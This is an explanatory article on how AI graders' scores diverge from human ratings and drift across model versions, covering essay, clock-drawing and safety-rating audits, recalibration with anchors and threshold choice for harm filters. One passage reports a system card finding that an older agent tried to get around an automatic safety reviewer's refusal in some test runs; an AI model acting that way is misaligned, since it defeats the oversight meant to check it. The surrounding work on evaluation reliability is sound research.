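The FDA also recommends Bland–Altman plots that mark each skin colour group separately, which would show a subgroup's bias. But none of the three criteria limits how often a device misses low oxygen. In the English hospitals, average bias differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points across 90 points of the skin tone scale, and the rate of missed cases differed by 5 to 35 percentage points. An oximeter with a bias difference near the lower end of that range could meet the draft's limits and still miss low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin.

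In *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* (Medical Brief), Lipnick and colleagues consider the draft a significant improvement but criticize several details. Manufacturers could still warm volunteers' hands, which improves circulation and may hide differences between skin tones. The draft requires only half of the darkest group to have very dark skin by instrument measurement, which could be as little as 12.5% of all participants. Lipnick and colleagues also warn that few laboratories can run studies of 150 people, so the recommendation could reduce the number of oximeters on the market or raise their price. They would allow smaller studies when a manufacturer can justify the size.

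The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA had made finishing it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means it will publish the final version if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 recommendations remain in place. Neither version is legally binding. According to Sleep Review, only 25% of manufacturers' public summaries for oximeters that the FDA had cleared since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

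## Audits of AI graders against human raters

AI graders can't be checked against a direct measurement, as oximeters can against a blood test, so researchers compare their scores with people's. In 2026, several teams gave language models and people the same items to score. Most of the items were essays, drawings or translations, which are easier to rate than harm. Harm graders may make larger or smaller errors, but the audits show what kinds of error a correlation can miss.

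### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

The most detailed audit is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated marking competition; access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, ended partway through the study. Each model scored every essay at least three times.

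On the Portuguese essays, all twelve graders had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Education researchers call a rater's tendency to give low marks "severity", which is unrelated to the severity of harm. The table shows five of the graders. The last column is the squared bias divided by the mean squared difference from the human scores.

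| Grader | r | Average bias | Typical error | Share of squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 | 165 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | 46% |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 216 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | 60% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation with human raters, but their average scores were 149 points apart. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of all twelve graders and Nova Lite had the lowest, but their typical errors were equal.

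The human scores for these essays came from websites that correct students' practice work, with no record of who marked each essay. If those markers were generous, the AI graders' biases would look too negative. The 219-point spread between the AI graders doesn't depend on the markers, because every AI grader scored the same essays.

The English essays provide a better reference because two trained raters scored each one. On average, the two raters differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores among the eleven AI graders was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays, and every grader scored lower than the human raters on all four sets. The best graders had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one of the raters, while the two raters had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 with each other. The lower correlations on the Portuguese essays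 may therefore be partly due to noisy human scores.

A team cannot measure a grader's severity once and apply the same correction everywhere. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but on the English essays it was slightly stricter on average than Sonnet 4.6, the strictest grader in Portuguese. The wording of the instructions also affected how severe the graders were relative to each other. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking guides, the graders' order from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same for Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed more for English (0.56).

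### New versions with different standards

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, four of them from the same product line and one made up of two generations of Llama. In all five pairs, replacing the older model with the newer one shifted the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score | r, old and new | Weighted kappa, old and new |
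|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.38 |

The correlation never fell, and it rose by at most 0.03. A team that tracked only r would have seen the move from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 as a small improvement, even though the new version scored the same essays 133 points lower. This drop is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, so a school that switched versions between years might conclude that its students had become much worse writers.

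Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa would also stay level while severity changed, but kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs. A team can therefore use kappa to notice that something has changed, but not to tell whether scores went up or down, or by how much. Rescoring a fixed set of essays with both versions would show the direction and size of the change. With 20 essays, this check would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays. The models ran on Amazon's servers, so some of the shifts could come from the software that runs the models rather than the models themselves. Separating these two causes would take controlled version swaps.

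### What calibration repaired

After the main study, Sunkavalli ran tests, which were not pre-registered, of whether a small set of human-scored essays, called anchors, could be used to correct the graders' scores. The simplest correction adds the average difference between human and grader scores on the anchors to every later score. On essays that were not anchors, this reduced the typical error, averaged over the graders, from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors reduced it to 154. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about individual essays, which shifting or rescaling the scores cannot remove.

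The benefit was larger for a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting the average with 100 anchors cut these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so the corrected grader still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the mark. In a safety filter, the same trade could mean blocking far fewer harmless answers but letting through many more harmful ones.

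Imperfect human scores don't explain most of the false fails. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli used the second trained rater as the standard, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6. Of all the essays in the set, the median uncorrected grader failed 66% that this rater had passed, compared with 4% for the first trained rater.

Averaging several scores of an essay from the same model would not have helped much, because differences between repeated scores accounted for only 8% of the variance in the Portuguese data, about half as much as differences in severity between the graders.

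### Graders that avoid the ends of the scale

A single correction works only if the bias is the same for weak and strong essays. On the Portuguese essays, the AI graders scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below. This looks like score compression, in which a grader's marks bunch towards the middle of the scale. However, random error in the human scores could produce the same pattern, as in the dispute over Bland–Altman plots.

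Sunkavalli used the two trained raters of the English essays to separate these explanations. Grouping essays by the first rater's score and comparing the graders' scores with the second rater's removes the problem if the two raters' errors are independent. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The Portuguese figures therefore probably exaggerate compression, and a team would have to check for it on its own material.

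Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found compression in a medical test. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking people to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (unrecognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. They gave four language models the scoring rules and 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

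| Grader | Average size of error | Scores within one point | Impaired drawings flagged (sensitivity) | Intact drawings passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

Between 81% and 92% of the scores were within one point of the human score, but scoring a 4 as a 3 is a one-point error that classifies an intact drawing as impaired. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 72% of the intact drawings. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the share of scores within one point fell by only three percentage points, while specificity fell from 81% to 45%.

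GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Some bunching toward the middle is unavoidable on a scale with fixed ends, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it also reflects how GPT-5 tends to score, since the model gave the top score to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4.

GPT-5 distinguished between drawings better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could recognize the worst drawings but used the lowest score too seldom. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. Given only the rules, it apparently couldn't tell these two groups apart, and recalibrating its scores would not fix that.

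Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt helped mainly at the top of the scale, where the share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%. For 0s, the share rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical vocabulary, in case the model was being cautious about diagnoses. This made the scoring worse, and only 5% of the 5s then received a 5.

Compression at the top of the scale does not affect this screening decision, since 4 and 5 both count as intact. The false alarms come from intact drawings that the models scored 3 or lower. A study that looked only at how often graders use the extreme scores would not reveal these false alarms.

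### Consistent scores that are too high

AI graders are not always too strict. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models from 2024 that can run on a personal computer. Both models and nine people rated 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

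| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average bias | +23 | +10 |
| Average size of error | 28 | 19 |
| Same score all three times | 97% | 92% |

The human raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, so noise in their ratings cannot explain the low correlations. Each of the two models nearly always gave an answer the same score when grading it again, but Llama 3, the more consistent of the two, had larger errors.

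Such a small model probably wrote many poor answers. If so, a grader that avoids low scores would rate them too high, so the positive bias could be another form of compression. It could also be plain leniency, and the overall averages are not enough to tell which.

Correlation was a poor guide to which kinds of question Qwen2.5 graded most accurately. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on factual questions and 0.15 on following instructions, but its average error was larger on the factual questions (19 points, compared with 16).

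### Safety ratings without human labels

Two of the 2026 studies tested ratings of safety itself, but neither had human labels to compare them with. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for organizations, such as Norwegian public agencies, that may have to choose between language models before a labelled safety test exists in their language. One model audits the candidate by questioning it, and another grades the conversation on a five-step scale, with critical failure at the bottom.

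Gautam and colleagues first checked whether the scores could separate ordinary models from copies with their refusal behaviour removed. When a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters was both auditor and grader, the AUROC for average scores over a whole set of scenarios was between 0.98 and 1.00. They also counted how often a grader gave a single conversation one of the two mildest ratings, "low" or "pass", when GPT-5 had rated it "critical" or "high".

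| Grader | Critical or high cases rated low or pass |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 44% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion and 122 billion parameters | about 10% |
| GPT-5 compared with itself | 4% |

The grader that separated safe and unsafe models almost perfectly still missed about one serious case in ten. Gautam and colleagues rejected rank correlation as a test because a grader can rank models correctly while understating the severity of their worst failures. These miss rates treat GPT-5's ratings as correct, so a grader could have a low miss rate even if it and GPT-5 both overlooked many dangerous answers.

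The other study, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models several yes-or-no questions about the same responses. Of the English requests, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 more obvious harms such as violence and crime. The table shows how often pairs of graders gave the same verdict. The figures in brackets are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

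| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence, crime and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90% (0.19) | 90% (0.78) |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |

The lower alpha for refusals in the advice category is another effect of a rare label, since the model almost never refused to give advice. The alpha of −0.04 for safety has a further cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it, while the other graders were far more lenient. One dissenter is enough to make alpha negative. Suppose five graders call every response safe and the sixth calls 79% of them unsafe. Five of the 15 possible pairs include the sixth grader, so raw agreement is 1 − 0.79 × 5/15, or 74%, and alpha is −0.15. The majority vote would be "safe" for every response, but without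 human labels nobody can tell whether the majority or the dissenter is right.

### When a biased grader still ranks models correctly

A constant bias doesn't matter if the only aim is to compare models that the same grader has scored. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) is a benchmark of language skills in 30 languages. In one task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three AI graders rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists rated 300 of the results. The correlation between the average human and average AI scores was 0.78, and the AI graders scored 0.21 points lower than the linguists on average. Burkert and colleagues argue that the lower scores leave the rankings intact because the same graders score every model.

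The algebra supports them if the bias is constant. In the validation sample, the bias was −0.29 for widely used languages, −0.35 for a middle group and 0.00 for languages with little training data. These differences largely cancel when every model translates into the same languages, but in a comparison between languages the graders would make translations into widely used languages look about 0.3 points worse than they should. That is about 0.07 on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale, far too little to explain the gap between German (0.88) and Fijian (0.29).

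Part of the bias may come from sampling, because Burkert and colleagues chose the 300 items in equal numbers from each band of AI scores, although most translations score near the top. This overrepresents items whose AI scores were low by chance, which the linguists would rate higher. The effect should be weakest for languages in which poor translations are common, which fits the bias of zero for the least-resourced group. The even spread of scores also tends to raise the correlation above what it would be in ordinary use.

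Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which essay grader had the highest weighted kappa with people, and found no reversal larger than chance would produce. The test could detect only differences above about 0.11, which is large given that the kappas of all twelve graders lay between 0.18 and 0.38, so smaller reversals remain possible.

Bias is not always the main problem. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, used three AI graders to score 200 outputs on each of several measures, such as whether a summary is factually correct.

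| Measure | Alpha (agreement on scores) | Average Spearman's rho (agreement on order) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Correctness of summaries | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Match of topics | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant text | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Rho and alpha were almost equal, so Dalerci and colleagues concluded that miscalibration was not the main cause of disagreement. If the graders had differed only in severity, they would have ranked the outputs in the same order, and rho would have been well above alpha. Some graders were more severe than others. GPT-4o Mini's faithfulness scores averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for Mistral Large 3, and it gave the lowest score on 90% of the outputs. It accepted a claim only if the source stated it explicitly, whereas Llama 3.3 also accepted reasonable inferences. But these differences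 in severity were small compared with the disagreement about individual outputs, which would remain even after adding a constant to each grader's scores.

### Agreement among graders is not agreement with people

Dalerci and colleagues compared graders only with one another. Even high agreement would not have shown that they matched human judgment, because models can make the same mistakes. Models may have learned from similar text or may all respond to surface features such as a confident tone.

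Tiwari's data show how large the shared part can be. The two small models had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human raters. If the models' scores shared only what each had in common with the human ratings, their correlation would be the product of 0.28 and 0.34, about 0.09. By the formula for three correlations in the discussion of stand-in references, the parts of their scores unrelated to the human ratings have a correlation of 0.48, so most of the correlation between the two models comes from something other than what the human raters saw.

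This limits the value of a panel of graders. If the two models' scores have the same spread, their average has a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings, barely above the 0.34 of the better model alone. If their errors were independent, the correlation would have been 0.42. In either case, the average would still have a bias of about 16 points, because both models score too high.

A panel works better when each grader tracks human judgment. In M-GATE, the average correlation was 0.83 between two graders, 0.71 between two linguists, and about 0.65 between a grader and a linguist. The panel's correlation of 0.78 is between the average of three graders' scores and the average of three linguists' ratings. Based on the pairwise correlations, averaging the linguists' ratings alone would raise the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.72, and averaging the graders' scores would add only about 0.05 more.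 Over half of the improvement therefore comes from a less noisy human reference rather than better AI scores.

### What validation papers report

A review of AI graders in healthcare found a median correlation of 0.69 with human ratings across 13 studies. Even after the best straight-line correction, a correlation of 0.69 would leave a typical error of 72% of the standard deviation of the human ratings (√(1 − 0.69²) ≈ 0.72).

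*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a benchmark for AI graders, uses a two-step test. A grader must first correlate strongly with human scores. The second step compares the grader's kappa with human raters to the kappa between human raters. A grader that always marks one point too low can pass the first step, but its kappa will usually be too low for the second. The difficulty of the second step depends on how closely the human raters agree with one another. Matching Tiwari's nine raters would be very difficult, but a mediocre grader could match raters who often disagree.

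## Experiments that replace the grader: how a scale drifts

A validation result applies only to the model and prompt tested, so a grader that passes may fail after an update. If a new version gives the same outputs different scores, the scale has drifted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two results for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of whether an agent tries to get around a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer. Sol tried in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on a slightly updated one, and the card doesn't explain the difference. A reader who compared a new model's result on the updated test with the old 5% could mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because graders, datasets and policies change.

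Even the wording of the grader's prompt can shift the scale. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers with 12 different prompts, all using the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. One prompt made GLM-5 look less safe than Sonnet (7.9% harmful answers against 5.8%), and another reversed the order (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is right.

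### Why an average cannot show what changed

Suppose a team tracks the invented harm grader's average score, and it rises from 29 to 35. The average equals 5 + 0.6 × mean harm, so mean harm may have risen from 40 to 50. But the average would also be 35 if mean harm stayed at 40 and a grader update raised the constant bias from 5 to 11, or the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.75.

With a yes-or-no grader, a small drift can look like a large change in safety. The graders used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pass 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flag 37.9% of safe ones. If 10% of a system's responses are hazardous, the graders will flag 0.1 × 83.6% + 0.9 × 37.9% = 42% of all its responses. If the hazardous share doubles to 20%, they will flag 47%. But a grader update that raised the false-flag rate from 37.9% to 43% would also bring the total flagged to 47%, even if the hazardous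 share stayed at 10%. The benchmark therefore compares each system with a fixed reference system under the same grader, which removes errors that affect both equally. According to its documentation, some errors vary between systems and types of attack, so they don't cancel.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They point out that measuring the new grader's accuracy doesn't resolve it, because the grader may be more capable, have different biases or do better on only one kind of item. Newer or larger models also aren't reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested six grader replacements across two model families, each on three datasets. Only the change from a very small Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to one with 4 billion clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets.

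### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the item's ratings on several criteria, w gives each criterion a weight, and b is an offset. The increasing function g converts the weighted total into a score, so a higher total means a higher score. An update can change the offset, the weights or the shape of g.

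In this invented example, a harm grader gives each answer two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how dangerous its subject is and one for how much usable detail it contains. The old version multiplies each rating by 5 and adds the results. The last three columns show three possible updates. One adds 10 to the total, one changes the weights to 7 for danger and 3 for detail, and one compresses the scale to 68 plus 4% of the old total, rounded to a whole number.

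| Answer | Danger | Detail | Old score | New offset | New weights | Flattened scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on nerve agents, with no method | 9 | 1 | 50 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Partial plan for a burglary | 5 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Guide to picking locks | 2 | 9 | 55 | 65 | 41 | 70 |
| Instructions for a pipe bomb | 8 | 8 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 71 |

The new offset is a change of origin. The average score moves but the order stays the same, and the remedy is to recalibrate, in this case by subtracting 10. More generally, recalibration can work whenever the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a single positive number c. The old weighted total is then recoverable from the old score by undoing g and b, and the new score follows from it:

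new score = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

The new weights make the essay and the lock-picking guide swap places, although the average of the four scores barely moves (from 58.75 to 59.25). No formula can turn the old scores into the new ones, because the essay and the burglary plan both had 50 and now have 66 and 50. Zhang and Yang prove that some pair of items always changes order when the weights are not proportional and the items are varied enough. Some differences between items then leave the old total unchanged but raise the new one. If such a difference is adjusted to lower the old total very slightly, the new total still rises, so the two versions rank that pair in opposite orders. The remedy is to rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.

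The flattened scale loses resolution because most items receive nearly the same score, even though the grader's written explanations may still describe differences between them. Recalibration doesn't help when there is almost no variation left to rescale, so the remedy is to withdraw the new version of the grader or find a prompt that works with it.

### Three updates tested on the same items

Zhang and Yang tested three model updates: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. All are open-weight models, so researchers can keep each version fixed. The test items were 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences, with scores and confirmed flaws from human reviewers. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, a fixed set for comparing versions: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

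The next table gives the average shift, measured in standard deviations of the scores, and Kendall's tau between the two versions. It also gives tau between repeat runs of the same version, since a grader that samples its answers at random will not reproduce its own ranking exactly.

| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Tau, old and new version | Tau, repeat runs of old; of new |
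|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 |

The Qwen result contradicts the common belief that newer graders are stricter. Zhang and Yang class it as mainly a change of origin, and the Gemma result as a change of order. Gemma's average shift on the other proposals is too small to distinguish from zero.

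The new version of Mistral could no longer distinguish between most proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, which is better evidence of the failure than the average shift or the turnover in the top 30%. It also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but that figure is unstable because 86% of pairs were tied, so the top 30% depends heavily on how the software breaks ties. Turnover was about 34% in a later comparison that included repeat runs, and 38% between two runs of the old version.

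Mistral 3.2 still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's count did. Only the step from assessment to score had failed. Changing the randomness of its sampling made no difference, but when Zhang and Yang paraphrased the instructions, the share of anchors with the most common score fell from 90% to between 50% and 73%. When it reviewed computer code, its most common score covered only 31% of items, so validating it on code would have missed its failure on proposals.

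A new grader can shift the scale and still be better than the one it replaces. The Qwen and Gemma updates both separated sound anchors from flawed ones much more clearly than their predecessors did. Gemma 4's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five versions tested. Keeping Gemma 3 for continuity would therefore mean using a worse grader.

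### Testing whether the versions merely knew different things

Two versions might disagree because one has more information about the subject of a proposal. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same extra information, in separate calls and in random order. Some calls included neutral facts extracted from the proposal, and others included a short list of its defects. Each kind of information had a placebo: general facts about the field, or a list of defects from a different proposal. Mistral received only the defect lists.

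Shared facts reduced the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations across Qwen and Gemma, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.14 or more. This is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause. For Qwen, the gap was 0.32 without extra information, 0.24 with relevant facts and 0.15 with irrelevant facts, which served as a placebo. Because the placebo reduced the gap more, the effect probably came from the format of the longer prompt rather than from the facts.

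Defect lists reduced the gap for Qwen, but the result did not replicate for Mistral. The experiment does not show whether better evidence would help, because the neutral facts touched on only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had confirmed, and the defect lists on about 29%.

### What a single correction repaired

A single correction gives every item with the same old score the same new score. In the invented example with new weights, the essay and the burglary plan both had an old score of 50, and the best replacement is 58. That is the average of their new scores, but it is 8 points off for each.

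The real updates showed a similar pattern. For Qwen, a straight-line correction fitted to 40 or 80 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about four fifths of the average gap on the rest. But even a line fitted to all the proposals reduced the standard deviation of the item-by-item gaps only from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen, and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. A curved correction that always increases would not restore the order either.

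Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. When Zhang and Yang ran both versions again, the gaps between versions on individual items had a correlation of only 0.25 with those from the first run for Qwen, so most of the variation in Qwen's gaps does not reflect a lasting difference between the versions. The correlation for Gemma was 0.81, so the evidence for a change of order is much stronger there.

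Zhang and Yang also note that the new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. They conclude that no overall correction could represent this reversal. The reversal alone doesn't prove this, because stretching the old scores away from the middle would also lower weak proposals and raise strong ones. The low tau and the failure of the fitted line are better evidence that more than the spread of Gemma's scores had changed.

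### Auditing a new version before using it

Sunkavalli, whose essay graders shifted between versions, advises teams to fix the version they use and rescore a set of anchors on a schedule. Zhang and Yang turn this into a series of tests that needs about 200 calls:

1. Check the resolution. If more than half of the new scores have the same value, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, do not use the new version.
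2. Check the order. If tau between the versions is lower than tau between repeat runs of either version, score everything again or keep the old version.
3. Check the decisions. If the versions put more than 10% of anchors on different sides of the threshold, recalibrate the scores.

The order of the tests matters because a grader with flattened scores will usually fail all three, and a team that started with the third might try to recalibrate scores that no longer vary. The first test also needs both of its criteria. Mistral's separation between sound and flawed anchors was 0.24, so close to the limit that Mistral failed that criterion in only about half of the resampled anchor sets, but the 93% concentration of its scores was unmistakable.

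Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two new pairs of graders. When the grader changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores on the anchors became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the threshold. The audit recommended recalibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed the threshold. Recalibrating with the anchors reduced that share to 19%. The audit also recommended recalibration when the grader changed from one DeepSeek model to another, but nobody tested whether it helped.

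These trials used only the first and third tests. Tau between the two GPT versions was 0.85 on the anchors, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeat runs, so the second test as written would have called for rescoring instead. All three open-weight updates would fail it too, including Qwen, which the researchers treat as suitable for recalibration. To be usable, this test would need a threshold for how large a drop in tau matters.

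Estimates from anchors can also get the size of a shift wrong. They were too high for Gemma (0.30 against 0.11) and too low for the GPT pair (0.45 against 0.73). About 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the diagnosis for the working open-weight graders, if the set deliberately included both sound and flawed items. But five pairs of graders are too few to show how often each kind of drift occurs, and none of the items concerned safety. Qwen's clear shift on proposals almost disappeared on code, so a team with a harm grader would need to draw anchors from its own outputs.

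### Deciding whether the system or the grader drifted

An audit helps when the team knows that the grader is about to change. A company that uses a grader over the internet may not be told of a change, and may notice only that its product's scores have fallen. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to find the cause. The team sets aside fixed items with human ratings, called anchors, and has the current grader rescore one at regular intervals. Changes to the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's ratings and the human ratings shifts, the grader has changed.

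With all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for one anchor is y = (grader's score − human rating + 1) / 2, which also lies between 0 and 1. Let q be the average gap when monitoring starts. To test whether the grader has become stricter, the method starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each rescored anchor by

1 + λ(q − y)

A second stake, with the sign of the bracket reversed, tests for leniency. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results and is small enough that the stake cannot go below zero. If the grader has not changed, the average of y is q, so the average multiplier is 1 and the stake does not grow on average. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that such a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Five rating scales require ten stakes, so if the team raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at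 most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team checks.

Ordinary significance tests lose this protection when a team repeats them. Li simulated the common practice of running a test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. Repeated testing gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the stakes.

A separate monitor raises an alarm when the product's scores fall. Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it, and otherwise to the product. If only the product has changed, the rule has a statistical guarantee of at most a 10% chance of wrongly attributing the change to the grader. The guarantee doesn't cover the opposite mistake, attributing a change in the grader to the product, which happens whenever the product alarm comes more than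 the set number of items before the anchor alarm.

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Each run contained 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. When a more lenient Gemini model replaced the original grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed it to the product. This was an easy test of attribution, because the lenient grader gave higher scores and the monitor for product changes detects only falling scores.

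A stricter prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With 200 anchors, one rescored after every five items, and a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on answers and all 120 on summaries. The method needed enough anchors. In a simulation with a larger artificial shift, only 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items, and a waiting period of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

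In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had really become worse too. Li still counts "grader" as the correct verdict in these runs, because a changed grader makes the product alarm unreliable. A safety team would have to correct the grader and then check the product again, or it could dismiss a real decline. The method was also less sensitive to changes in the product than to changes in the grader. With the same number of anchors, when only the product had declined, it identified this correctly in 41 of 60 runs on answers.

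Li's stakes respond only to a change in the average gap, so they don't tend to grow if an update reorders the items but leaves the average on each rating scale unchanged, as the new weights nearly did in the invented example. Comparing the old and new rankings of the anchors, as in Zhang and Yang's second test, could reveal the reordering.

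## Why a score that ranks well can still have its safety threshold in the wrong place

Even if a grader's scale never drifts, a cut-off can fail because the same number can correspond to different levels of harm on the grader's scale and the outcome's. The team from earlier wants to block answers with a true harm of 70 or more. In the running example, 6.7% of answers reach that level, and the harm grader separates them from the rest very well, with an AUROC of 0.985. But if the team blocks answers that the grader scores 70 or higher, it blocks only 0.06% of all answers and misses over 99% of the ones it wants to block.

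Answers with a true harm of 70 score only 47 on average. An answer would need a true harm of 108 to score 70 on average. Moving the threshold to 47 helps, but random error still puts half of the answers with a true harm of exactly 70 below it. To do better, the team has to decide what share of harmful answers it can tolerate missing and find the threshold that gives that miss rate.

| Cut on the proxy | Answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Chance that an answer scoring exactly at the cut is harmful |
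|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.06% | 99% | almost none | almost 100% |
| 49 | 5.7% | 31% | 1.2% | 50% |
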